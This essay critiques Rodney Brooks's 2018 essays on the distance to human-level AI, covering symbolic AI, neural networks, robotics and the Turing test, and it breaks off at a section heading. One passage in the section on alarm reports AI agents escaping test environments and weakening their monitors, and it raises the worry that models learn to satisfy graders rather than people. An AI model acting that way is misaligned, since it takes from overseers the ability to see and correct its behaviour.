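# Rodney Brooks's "Steps Toward Super Intelligence," parts one and two

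## The 2018 essays and their claim that human-level AI was centuries away

"Steps Toward Super Intelligence" is a four-part essay on the future of artificial intelligence by the Australian roboticist Rodney Brooks. He posted all four parts on his blog on July 15, 2018, according to his index to the series, *Future of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*. Brooks asks what researchers still have to learn before they can build a machine as intelligent as a person. He guesses that this will take them hundreds of years.

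Brooks received a PhD in computer science from Stanford in 1981 and joined the MIT faculty in 1984, according to MIT CSAIL's page *Rodney Brooks*. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) writes that he directed MIT's AI laboratory and then its successor, CSAIL, from 1997 to 2007, and founded the companies iRobot, Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI. iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In the mid-1980s Brooks developed behavior-based robotics, in which a robot runs many simple links from sensing to action in parallel, without a full internal model of the world. He has often tried to build the abilities he describes as hard for robots.

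In Part I of the essay, *How We Got Here*, Brooks describes four past approaches to AI and scores them against a human child. In Part II, *Beyond the Turing Test*, he proposes testing machines on two jobs, caring for an old man at home and planning a hospital ward. These would replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who converse with it take it for a person. Part III, *Hard Things Today*, lists seven things AI could hardly do in 2018, such as reading a book or debugging a program. Part IV, *Things to Work on Now*, sets four goals for researchers, each defined by the abilities of children of a particular age.

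The title of Brooks's essays is a homage to *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. Minsky named five areas for research: search, three ways of controlling search (pattern recognition, learning and planning), and induction. Brooks noted that pattern recognition and learning had since moved well beyond search, and he accepted that his own list might become outdated just as fast. But he was "pretty confident" that whatever made it outdated would not come from "the hot topics of today."

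That bet went badly. The hot topic of 2018 was deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The systems that have done most to make the essay look dated, large language models (LLMs), are also based on deep learning. They are neural networks that learn to predict text, and they underlie ChatGPT and Claude. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks himself traces their development in a single line from the neuron models of 1943 through the image-labelling networks of 2012.

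### Whom Brooks was answering

Some small research groups had adopted the name artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for AI with the general competence of a human. Brooks objected that they presented this goal as new when the whole field had held it since 1956. He was even more critical of people who warned of Super Intelligence (his spelling), meaning AI beyond human level. They expected it to arrive soon, improve itself until humans could not match it, and quite possibly kill everyone.

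That April, in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Brooks had reviewed the publication list of an unnamed Bay Area institute that works on making AGI safe. He counted 93 items since 2001. Of these, 36 were predictions of when AGI would arrive, and he found none that anyone else had used. He announced that his first aim for the coming essay was to "stop people worrying about imminent super intelligent AI."

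Brooks's count may be right, but his survey wrongly left out OpenAI and DeepMind, laboratories that had money and computers. A reader pointed out under the same post that OpenAI gave building safe AGI as its mission and that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, also used the term.

### Performance and competence

Much of Brooks's writing about hype depends on the distinction between performance and competence, which he drew in a 2015 piece, *Mistaking Performance For Competence*. Performance is success at a particular task, while competence is the general ability we would infer if a person did the same task.

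When a person does one task well, we can usually infer that they have related abilities. In an example from Brooks's *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), a stranger in a foreign city gives us fluent, sensible directions, so we assume they can also tell us how to pay for the bus. The same inference can fail completely with machines. In November 2014 the *New York Times* ran a photo that a Google program had captioned "A group of young people playing a game of Frisbee." A person who could write that caption could also say roughly how far someone can throw a Frisbee, whether you can eat one, and whether a three-month-old can play. The program could not, because it had learned to map pixels to strings of words and had no way to take in a question.

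The Frisbee questions no longer separate people from machines, since an LLM that accepts images can caption the photo and answer them all. Brooks still applies his point to LLMs. In a passage quoted in *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*, he argues that people hear facile language and conclude that the system can reason like a person and do any white-collar job.

This is sound as a warning, but it doesn't tell anyone how much competence a given system has. It is also awkward, because the only evidence of competence is more performance. Brooks partly concedes this in Part IV, where he wants informed people to judge a system after long acquaintance rather than by a test. By that standard, an LLM that has handled a great many unrelated questions has shown an ability much broader than captioning, even if it still fails where no person would.

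### "Some things just take a long time"

Brooks begins his argument about time with historical examples of slow progress. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Rainer Weiss had sketched the successful method in 1967, when lasers and computers were already commercial products, but detection still took another forty-eight years. By 2018, people had been predicting for more than sixty years that controlled nuclear fusion was forty years away. Chemistry took millennia to develop, even though anyone who could turn lead into gold would have made a fortune. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can check quickly. Answering it requires no engineering, "just thinking," as Brooks writes, but it had been open in its current form for forty-seven years.

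Brooks adds that human-level AI is a problem of the same kind, only much more complex, and he suspects that it will therefore take hundreds of years. He also allows that humans may not be clever enough to build it at all, much as dolphins are not clever enough to build a robot dolphin. The abstract of a lecture he gave under nearly the same title, reproduced on Metacast's *Strachey Lecture* page, has the milder wording that human-level AI "could be centuries away."

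Brooks's historical examples do not by themselves support an estimate of centuries. Apart from chemistry, none had lasted more than ninety-nine years. AI was sixty-two years old in 2018, and a ninety-nine-year wait from 1956 would end in 2055. His estimate of "hundreds" of years depends entirely on the premise that intelligence is harder, which he bases on his own judgment and the hard problems in Part III.

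Brooks also picked his examples because they were slow. Nuclear fission went from discovery in 1938 to a working reactor in 1942, and an optimist could compile an equally biased list of fast cases like it. A fair test, which Brooks doesn't attempt, would use problems that looked hard at the outset, chosen without regard to how long each one took. He does say in the 2017 essay that deep learning took thirty years to succeed and that nobody saw its success coming, which is a reason to distrust long forecasts as well as short ones.

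The outlook for two of the examples has also changed. In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (November 2026), Brooks called practical fusion "more and more likely" within ten to twenty years. He chose the other example, P versus NP, as a problem of pure thought. In 2026 AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and in P versus NP's own field, theoretical computer science. Decades of failed human effort used to be decent evidence that a problem would stay open a good while longer, but that evidence is weaker now that AI systems can work on such problems too. The same applies to the research problems on the way to AGI, at least those that can be solved by thinking, without building and testing hardware.

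Brooks also made dated predictions in a table he published on January 1, 2018. NET with a year means "no earlier than" that year, and NIML means "not in my lifetime," which he defines as not before 2050. A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog is NET 2048, as he restates it in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026). A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or an understanding of people like a six-year-old's, is NIML. These forecasts, like the claim of "hundreds of years," have a built-in advantage because only an early arrival can prove them wrong. They are correct even if the predicted technology never arrives.

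### One missing piece or a hundred

In Part II, Brooks responds to critics who compared his pessimism about AI to the physicist Lord Kelvin's claim, made less than a decade before the Wright brothers flew, that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. Brooks says earlier experimenters seemed to have enough lift and engine power but couldn't control the aircraft, and the Wrights flew once they had solved that problem. He considers whether AI might also have been missing just one idea, and whether deep learning might be that idea, but answers that AI lacks "at least a hundred such things."

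The figure is rhetorical, but in Part III Brooks gives examples of what he would count. People see a stop sign as red in almost any lighting, although the light reaching the eye varies greatly. They can tell over the phone whether a caller is driving or standing in a large empty building. Brooks thinks human perception has perhaps a hundred tricks like these, and that a robot will need them to function in our world.

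However, far fewer than a hundred new ideas might be enough to supply a hundred missing abilities. Eight months after the essay, the computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), from seventy years of AI research, that general methods which exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess and Go, researchers had worked for years to encode what good players know, but programs that used search and learning on bigger machines overtook theirs.

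LLMs fit Sutton's account well. Training one kind of network on text produced translation, programming and answers to common-sense questions, without anyone having to invent each one separately. Brooks's way of counting holds up better for physical work. In July 2026 he knew of no robot that could reliably do even one of the basic tasks of elder care, such as helping someone out of bed.

### The case against alarm

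Brooks thinks the fear of Super Intelligence is confused as well as premature. In Part I, he complains that the people who spread it have "no idea about how AGI or Super Intelligence will be built." When he argues with them, they tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful Super Intelligence will be. He calls this imagining magic. In the 2017 essay, he imagines handing Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton could not guess that it needs recharging, and he might well wonder whether it turns lead into gold. Nobody can refute a claim about what a machine will do without knowing the machine's limits.

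That is a good objection to claims of unlimited power, but it doesn't support Brooks's late date for AGI. If nobody in 2018 knew how to build AGI, nobody knew that it would take centuries.

This kind of reasoning led Brooks to a clearly wrong conclusion about how close AI was to understanding code, an ability it would need to improve itself. In response to the worry that an AI will rewrite its own code and grow rapidly more intelligent, he wrote in Part III that AI able to read, debug and write code was "not even in the same galaxy." He had written a short C routine that reverses a linked list, removed every meaningful name from it, and sent it to two colleagues. One guessed that it was walking down a list, and the other worked out on paper what it did. Brooks argued that an AI that understood the routine, even with the names put back, would already be in every programmer's toolkit, and that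 since no such tool existed, nobody could be close. Within about five years, chatbots were explaining code like this in seconds, and programmers adopted them, as he had said they would.

Not knowing how to build human-level AI doesn't make the danger low, either. Brooks argues separately that it is low, mostly in the 2017 essay. He dismisses the thought experiment about a machine that sets out to make paper clips and converts all the matter within reach into them. He says a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. That may be true, but the program could understand the harm and not care, as a con man does, and Brooks doesn't address that possibility. He also observes that people lived for thousands of years alongside horses, which are stronger than we are and have desires of their own, with "not a single theorem" about them. But horses were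 never more intelligent than people, as a superintelligent machine would be.

Brooks is more persuasive on warning signs. He expects merely annoying and grumpy machines to come first, then belligerent ones, all long before any evil super intelligence, with people adjusting the technology along the way. In a footnote to Part II, he writes that if AI systems that are not yet quite super start to lose respect for humans, "we will change them."

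Some events in 2026 support this. Brooks reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, pulled back from freeway driving in May after a number of safety incidents, which happened in public. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, are a harder case. Developers disclosed during the year that agents had escaped from test environments and that some had weakened the systems monitoring them. People found out and tightened the controls, so the early warnings Brooks promised have come. But "we will change them" assumes that we can see what needs changing, and an agent that tampers with its monitoring undermines that assumption.

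Researchers also worry that a model rewarded for high scores during training may learn to satisfy the grader instead of the people it is supposed to help, and that further training may then only teach it to look better. Whether companies racing each other will make expensive changes promptly is another question, and it depends more on people than on machines.

### Brooks in 2026

Brooks still expects progress to be slow. In his August 2026 post he says that people confuse four time scales. New research ideas need ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer; for LLMs he counts sixty. Hype takes months. In mid-2025 he saw no ads for AI agents on San Francisco's buses, and a year later they were on nearly every bus with an AI ad. Deployment at scale typically takes twenty years or more for software, and longer for hardware. In 1987 he heard his first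 talk about a self-driving car on a freeway, and Waymo now has a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Reshaping the world economy takes more than fifty years on top of that, as it did with electrification. When a commenter asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called the idea the "this time is different" mistake.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years, which is hard to reconcile with software taking twenty years to deploy. Brooks could fairly answer that chatting with a program is a much smaller change than re-engineering a business around it. But deployment could be slow even if someone built human-level AI next year, whereas in 2018 he thought scientists would need centuries to discover how to build it.

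Brooks now sounds less certain about discovery than he did in 2018, when he was willing to guess how far away human-level AI was. His November post is mostly about steam power, which from 1712 onward transformed mining, manufacturing, transport and finally electricity generation, but turned out to be the wrong technology for airplanes. Neural networks and reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, are having "tremendous success after success," Brooks writes. They may also reach their limits, so he wants researchers to start working on successors now. He asks when that might happen and how far the present methods can go first, and answers both questions with "We do not know."

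## Four approaches to AI, scored against a human child

In Part I, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks counts four main attempts at general AI. He dates symbolic AI from 1956, traditional robotics from 1968 and behavior-based robotics from 1985. He gives neural networks several dates, beginning in 1954, because researchers kept abandoning them and returning to them. He calls his descriptions "cartoon level," but in each he criticizes a specific limitation of the approach.

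### Symbolic AI and the Korean dictionary

A symbolic program stores knowledge as statements about symbols and derives new statements from them by rule. Brooks's example runs roughly like this:

- Every cat is a mammal.
- Fluffy is a cat.
- Therefore Fluffy is a mammal.

The program gets to the conclusion by matching the symbol "cat" in one statement with the same symbol in another. It never makes any use of the name, so it would do just as well with these:

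- Every g0537 is a g0083.
- g2536 is a g0537.
- Therefore g2536 is a g0083.

Even "is a" means something only to the human reader, and Brooks then replaces it with r0002. The inference is still valid, but nothing in the program connects g0537 with cats. Connecting symbols to the things and events they stand for is called symbol grounding, and Brooks's main criticism of symbolic AI is that it lacks this.

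Users often do the grounding. Someone using a search engine picks the search terms, reads the results and tries other terms if the results are poor. Brooks says one could argue that all the intelligence is in the user's head and the engine is a fancy index.

He then imagines a program that communicates only in Korean, and a user who knows no Korean but has a Korean-to-Korean dictionary. Every word the user looks up leads only to more Korean words. A human might still guess some of the meanings, because the dictionary describes a world that humans know, but an alien who had never encountered Earth would lack that knowledge.

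The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made nearly the same argument in 1990, using the example of a Chinese dictionary. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad was criticizing only symbolic AI, and he hoped that a hybrid of symbols and neural networks would solve the problem. Brooks mentions people with a similar hope and comments, "We're still a long way off."

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that a reader who has already learned enough words some other way can learn the rest from definitions. The question is then how many words are enough.

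LLMs have since been something like a test of the dictionary on a huge scale. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still maintains that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols. But *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, represent 4,442 word concepts. The models' representations closely matched people's except where the senses or bodily movement were involved, which is where Brooks would expect them to lag. GPT-4, which had also learned from images, did better than GPT-3.5. The agreement with people suggests that text carries a lot of information about the world, though it doesn't prove that the models understand it.

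### Neural networks and the Frisbee caption

Marvin Minsky wrote his 1954 doctoral thesis on neural networks but had given them up by 1956. In 1960 Frank Rosenblatt published results from a machine that modeled a single neuron. Minsky and Seymour Papert analyzed the limits of such models in a 1969 book, which according to Brooks halted the field for years. The field revived in 1986, faded after about a decade, and revived again in 2006 as deep learning.

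An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight and adds up the results. It then converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, commonly with the sigmoid function, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For example, a neuron with inputs 1 and 0.5 and weights 2 and −1 computes the sum 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5 and outputs f(1.5), about 0.82. If the neuron is meant to detect cats, we can read this as an 82% probability that the picture contains a cat.

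The network learns by changing its weights, using the derivative of the sigmoid to calculate how much a small change would affect the output. The derivative is f(x)(1 − f(x)), which requires only the output. Here it is 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.15. Suppose the picture has no cat in it, so the output should have been near 0. Reducing the first weight by 0.1 lowers the sum by 0.1 and the output by about 0.015. The same reduction in the second weight has half the effect because its input is only 0.5. Training repeats small corrections like these over many labelled images.

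This works directly for the neurons that produce the final answer, since the label gives their correct output. Neurons in earlier layers have no such label. Backpropagation solves this by working backward from the error at the output and calculating, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed to it. Brooks calls it a 1980s invention in Part I, but in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) he traces its history back to Leibniz's chain rule of 1676. Rosenblatt had the idea of propagating errors backward by 1962 but didn't know how to do it.

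Sigmoid neurons make this difficult in deep networks. Their derivative is at most 0.25, and the error signal is multiplied by it at every layer. Unless the weights are large, ten layers shrink the signal to about a millionth of its original size. Networks in the 1980s usually had two or three layers. After 2006, better training methods, faster computers and far more data made twelve layers practical.

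Brooks complains that people still do much of the work. They design the network's layout, choose the output labels, label the training data, and rearrange the network if it fails to learn. He also thinks that what the network learns is shallow, and cites the Frisbee caption of November 2014 as an example.

That same month, *Show and Tell*, by Google researchers Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), described a captioning program made of two networks. One turns the image into a list of numbers, and the other turns those numbers into a sentence, one word at a time. On one set of photos, the program scored 59 on a measure of how many of its words also appear in human captions. The previous best was 25, and people score about 69.

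That performance is impressive, but the measure doesn't test whether a program knows what a Frisbee is. Brooks also asked about a Frisbee's shape, how many people play at once and whether today's weather was suitable. The captioning program could answer none of his Frisbee questions. He grants that its words had "a sort of grounding" in the look of nearby pixels, which is more than g0537 has, but they had no connection to anything else.

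### Robots that make maps

Early AI researchers also tried to ground symbols by building robots. Brooks traces this approach to Donald Pieper's 1968 work at Stanford on computer control of robot arms. A typical system worked out the geometry of a scene from a camera image, attached symbols to the shapes, and passed the symbols to a planning program. In 1970 a robot at MIT looked at a stack of blocks and tried to copy it.

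Researchers had to simplify the world to make this work. Shakey, a mobile robot in California, operated under carefully controlled lighting in a room of large blocks and wedges, with each face painted a different matte color. Hans Moravec's Cart could go outdoors by 1979, but it took about fifteen minutes to move one meter, and shadows that shifted in the meantime interfered with its navigation.

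Brooks thinks the field then drifted into demonstrations for their own sake. He writes that forty years of AI research had almost no practical effect on factory robots, which follow detailed scripts. He exempts the robots made by his own company, Rethink Robotics.

Mapping was the great exception. A robot can't measure exactly how far it has moved or turned, and the errors accumulate. If it turns one degree too far and then drives ten meters, it ends up about seventeen centimeters to one side of its estimated position, and every later observation goes on the map in the wrong place. In late 1984 Brooks and Raja Chatila, a researcher in Toulouse, independently found a way to correct these errors, called loop closing. When a robot recognizes a landmark it has passed before, it can work back through everything it observed in between and reduce the uncertainty at each step.

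By 1991 Hugh Durrant-Whyte and John Leonard, then at Oxford, had put the problem in better mathematical form. It became known as SLAM, for simultaneous localization and mapping, because the robot has to build a map while working out where it is on it. Hundreds of researchers improved on their work, dropping symbols altogether in favor of geometry and statistics, and self-driving cars and drones came to depend on it. Such a map can show precisely where an obstacle is but not what it is, so Brooks calls the approach "very poor in semantic content."

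### Robots without a full model

By 1985 Brooks was "very frustrated" with using more and more mathematics to track his robots' uncertainty about the world. Insects got around well with very few neurons, and he doubted that evolution had started by giving them three-dimensional models. He thought it must have started with simple connections between perception and action.

Brooks's alternative was behavior-based robotics. *Intelligence without Representation* (Jordanous, 2020) gives wandering and avoiding obstacles as examples of the behaviors. Each behavior responds to its own small part of the sensor data, and no central program directs them. Two behaviors can easily conflict, as when one drives the robot forward and another steers it away from a chair. A rough rule then determines which prevails, without using a model of the room. As the robot moves, the sensor data changes and the behaviors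 respond again.

One of Brooks's robots, Herbert, collected drink cans around the MIT laboratory, where people and objects kept moving. A traditional robot would have had to compare what it sensed with an internal model and recalculate whenever the two differed. Brooks's slogan was that it is better "to use the world as its own model." Jordanous notes that critics thought Brooks rejected all internal representation, which he later denied. He accepted partial models, but rejected complete ones and explicit goals for a central program to choose among.

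Both reviewers of Brooks's founding paper recommended against publishing it, but the editor overruled them. In Part I, Brooks credits the approach with putting more than twenty million robots in people's homes. By July 2026, he put the number of iRobot's cleaning robots at 55 million. The company has not done as well, and the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, describes it as bankrupt.

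Brooks admits that behavior-based robots can't replan from scratch as symbolic systems can, and that they produce at best "proto symbols." People outside the field have complained to him that they were promised superintelligent robots and got vacuum cleaners, and he apologizes and says the work is still in progress.

### Six hundred points for a child

At the end of Part I, Brooks scores the four approaches from one to three, where three means a real strength. In his view, symbolic AI is good at composition, because one part of a program can pass symbols to another. Neural networks are the best at grounding, which here means getting meaningful symbols out of images and sounds. Traditional robotics has spatial understanding, and behavior-based robotics comes closest to sentience. He adds a score for handling ambiguity and another for cognition, which he admits is subjective.

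Each approach totals eight or nine, and a human child totals six hundred. Each of the six columns is scored from one to three, so totals can only range from six to eighteen. The child's six hundred is therefore a joke about how far behind AI was and doesn't measure anything. The low totals are a little more informative, because Brooks describes each approach as having roughly one strength, and a three for that strength with a one in every other column makes eight.

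Brooks is also scoring his own invention. I think this shows in what he chose to score rather than in the totals, where behavior-based robotics also gets no more than eight or nine. He defines sentience as having an ongoing existence, reacting to the world within milliseconds and being able to act in it. By that definition his approach is the best we have, "by a long shot," and a Roomba is ahead of any system that answers questions. He doesn't score learning, although it was what neural networks did best and turned out to matter most over the next eight years.

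### Feeding symbols back in

Brooks marked neural networks down on composition because their symbols appear only as outputs, with "no way to feed them back in." This was already wrong in 2018. The captioning program that Vinyals and colleagues built chooses each word by its probability given the image and all the earlier words:

log p(S | I) = Σ log p(S_t | I, S_0, …, S_(t−1))

Here I is the image, S is the sentence, and S_t is the word at position t. The program writes a caption one word at a time, taking each word it picks as its next input, until it produces a stop signal. *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of image captioning, describes this as the usual procedure for such programs. Translation networks of 2014 could also read whole sentences as input.

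Brooks had a better point if he meant that these networks couldn't pass symbols to a separate process of reasoning. The captioning program reused its words only to finish the caption, but LLMs write out intermediate steps and use them in later ones, and one model can use another model's output. Brooks explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* that each new word "gets fed back" into the network. Neural networks can now use ordinary language for the kind of composition that he had credited to symbolic AI.

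Brooks also wrote in Part I that neural networks "have never been a complete system" and were useful as parts of symbolic or behavior-based ones. Today's AI agents often reverse this arrangement, with an LLM selecting the next step and calling conventional programs as tools.

### The knowledge behind a caption

Brooks also claimed that the Frisbee program had none of the knowledge needed for his questions "buried anywhere inside what it has learned." He was nearly right about that program. It could have learned a little from its captions about people playing Frisbee in groups, but hardly anything about whether babies can play.

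The claim does not hold for the models that replaced the earlier one. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that a vision-language model takes in an image and a question, and a language model uses both to write the answer. The model's knowledge of babies and Frisbees can come from its training text rather than the photo.

This has produced the opposite of the problem Brooks complained of, which was a program that could describe a picture but had no other knowledge. A model may now have learned so much about which things usually appear together that it can answer questions about a picture while barely using it. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) calls this knowledge "common sense" and introduces a test to get around it. The researchers generated deliberately counterintuitive images, so that a model relying on what is usual would answer wrongly.

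Common sense also remains an unsolved problem in computer vision. *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, finds that models often still lack the understanding people bring to complex scenes. The survey includes systems that only classify images or detect objects, and Brooks's criticism still applies to many of those.

### The "next big thing"

In his predictions of January 1, 2018, Brooks wrote that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that someone was already working on it and that papers about it existed. At the start of 2023 he guessed that it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks and symbols. By March he had decided that it was LLMs. *Attention Is All You Need*, the key paper, had appeared in June 2017.

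Brooks counts this prediction as a success, though he admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be LLMs. He reasoned that every big thing in AI has been around for years before most people notice it, which is a useful rule and worked here.

But LLMs are a form of deep learning, not a successor to it. In the same table, Brooks predicted that the popular press would report by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, and that investors would realize, in 2021 at the earliest, that a startup needed more than "X + Deep Learning." So he got the timing right but the direction wrong, and the direction mattered more to anyone deciding what to work on in 2018.

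### Brooks on LLMs

Brooks's main objection to LLMs is that they don't answer questions. In January 2026 he wrote that they produce "something that sounds like an answer" because they have learned which word is likely to come next, not facts about the world. Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* reports that he considers them masterful bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt held that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, need not think he knows the truth. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks compares building such systems to buying a random horse and training it in the hope that it will behave.

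ChatGPT misled Brooks himself the first time he used it. He was adapting a compiler to Apple's M1 chips, and it gave him detailed instructions for using certain library calls. The calls had plausible names but didn't exist. When he asked for the documentation, ChatGPT replied that there were no such calls and apologized.

Brooks is right that fluent answers can mix truth and invention with no visible sign of which is which. But his contrast between probabilities and facts is too sharp. A network that reliably predicts "Paris" after "the capital of France is" has stored something that functions as a fact. In his January 2025 scorecard he went further and wrote that LLMs are "essentially looking up the question in the weights." Lookup cannot explain the proofs of open conjectures that AI systems produced in 2026, because nobody had written those proofs down before.

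Brooks would surround LLMs with other mechanisms that keep them "boxed in." He credits Google's Gemini for linking to its sources, and says that coding assistants have made "real progress." I find this the most convincing part of his criticism. When a coding assistant compiles its own work, a call to a nonexistent library function shows up immediately as an error, and proof-checking software catches mistakes in mathematics the same way. Brooks adds that more training doesn't necessarily help, but developers also use the results of such checks to train the models, so external checks and training are not really alternatives.

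He also objects to the cost and size of leading models. Training one costs billions of dollars, and its hundreds of billions of weights fill more than a terabyte of memory, too much for a phone or a robot. Smaller, less capable models do run on phones. He thinks this creates an enormous incentive to replace the 1960-style neuron, and predicts that by 2036 there will be several candidates but no clear winner. He also points out that the neuron is primitive by the standards of modern neuroscience, but that seems to me a much weaker reason to replace it, given how much AI has achieved with it.

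Brooks's complaint about memory is the one that goes back most directly to Part I, where he called neural networks "transactional" and credited only his own approach with an ongoing existence. In January 2026 he wrote that LLMs still needed some form of memory for past events, and probably continuous updating of the model. Chatbots can now save notes on earlier conversations and read them later, which helps with remembering past events, but their weights generally stay the same between conversations.

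## Two jobs proposed in place of the Turing test

In Part II, Brooks tries to specify what a generally intelligent machine would have to do, which the scores in Part I don't show. He proposes two jobs, each of which the machine must do as well as a person. He prefers them to the Turing test because "stupid chat bots" had done well at it.

### What the Turing test measures

The British mathematician Alan Turing described the test in 1950 as a game in which a judge compares a machine with a person through typed messages. Brooks thinks Turing used the game as a rhetorical device for discussing objections to thinking machines, and doubts that he meant it as a benchmark. He blames the press for making it one. Serious researchers largely ignored the tournaments based on it.

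Turing offered the game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, so it was more than a device, but he set no pass mark. Brooks recalls him predicting a 70% chance of fooling a human by 2000, but Turing predicted that the average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from the test's criterion.

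Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego have since run the game under controlled conditions. They first reported their results in 2025, and *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the published version. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online, some of whom acted as judges and others as human witnesses. Each judge chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes. The researchers told some models to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang. A later round with 205 new participants allowed fifteen minutes.

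| Program | Persona | Minutes | Judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 5 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | no | 15 | 17% |

ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s and the kind of program Brooks was complaining about, did badly, so a well-run test can reject weak chatbots. But the far more capable GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, and giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its score without making it more intelligent. Judges mostly made small talk and took typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness." That seems a better reason to drop the test than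 the one Brooks gave.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to do better because models are trained on less Finnish and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the formal language. They ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2, lasting 30 to 100 minutes each. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and those who went by language were wrong more often than right. The model wrote its own role instructions from the rules of the game, and the researchers added only a limit on length. The judges clearly had no large advantage, though 36 games are too few to rule out a modest one.

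Machines were easier to detect by ear. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogues, human judges classified about 73% of them correctly.

In 2018 Brooks predicted that, in 2022 at the earliest, the press and researchers would move beyond the Turing test and Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as measures of progress. He later decided that this had happened, because press coverage of ChatGPT and similar systems largely left out the test. That was a little premature, since UC San Diego was still calling the Turing test "a major scientific benchmark" in 2026.

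### Birds and airplanes

People often tell Brooks that AI needn't imitate humans, just as airplanes don't imitate birds. He is willing to believe that human-level AI could work quite differently from a person, but he wants researchers to borrow from both engineering and biology. The Wright brothers learned from birds, and he credits the continued study of flying animals for the winglets on modern jets. Airplanes are faster than birds, but they still can't take us up to perch in a tree.

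Brooks's one condition is that people must be able to understand these systems and treat them with empathy. He says "we are going to have to like them," because otherwise people won't let the systems into their lives.

This condition combines getting along easily with a machine and understanding why it acts as it does, but people can do the first without the second. LLMs learned human conversation from human writing, and people readily use them, although nobody can tell the reasons for an answer by inspecting the weights. Brooks was right that familiarity helps, but most users haven't insisted on explanations. They would have more reason to do so in the two jobs he chose.

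### The elder care worker

The first job is elder care worker, or ECW. The ECW is a robot that spends ten or twenty years in the home of an aging man named Rodney, providing the physical help he needs to keep living there, but not companionship.

ECW has to know who is in the house and who should be. It must tell relatives, friends, regular visitors and delivery people apart without asking everyone to face the camera, and recognize someone who shouldn't come in. If someone walks into a crowded room and a person in similar clothes walks out a minute later, ECW should guess that they are the same person. It also has to learn what stays constant about people and what changes. Brooks complains that his bank's cash machine has asked him for over thirty years whether he wants to use Spanish today, though he has never said yes. A grandchild, however, may grow from a baby into a doctor.

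Rodney's speech will get worse. When he can't recall a noun and asks for "the red thing over there," ECW has to work out what he means from the room, the time of day and its knowledge of him. Brooks doubts that a robot could learn this from data on other old people, because each person works around missing words differently.

ECW also helps Rodney physically. At first it hands him things from high shelves. Later it coaches him in the bathroom, then steadies him, and eventually it may have to lift him on and off the toilet and wipe him. It also has to judge when urging him to do something for himself is good for him and when it is unkind. People who can no longer get in and out of bed alone often have to move into managed care, so Brooks thinks help with that task twice a day could keep Rodney at home for years.

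The conversational side of this job looks much more feasible than it did in 2018, when Brooks used the Amazon Echo as his point of comparison. LLMs are good at guessing a word from a roundabout description. The physical side has progressed much less. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that a few labs had demonstrated robots for single care tasks, but humanoid robots "fail dangerously" in extended contact with a person. He said no robot could sense and control forces well enough to support a frail body safely, and that machine learning alone would not fix this.

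Brooks had predicted that a robot able to help the elderly with several such tasks would arrive in 2028 at the earliest. In July 2026 he declared the prediction correct eighteen months early, because nobody had shown a robot doing even one of the tasks in a way that works "again and again." This is consistent with the lab demonstrations he had mentioned in January, since a lab can film one success without having a robot that can get someone out of bed safely every morning.

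Brooks is judging his own forecast, and a lab could still surprise him on a single task. But going from that to a product that does several such tasks in ordinary homes by the end of 2027 would be extraordinarily fast. He takes no pleasure in being right, because he had hoped the shortage of care workers would lead funders to pay for the basic research, and it didn't.

ECW is obviously flawed as a test of intelligence, because a robot could reason well and still fail if it couldn't lift an adult out of a bath. Plenty of intelligent people couldn't do that either.

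### Rodney's secret

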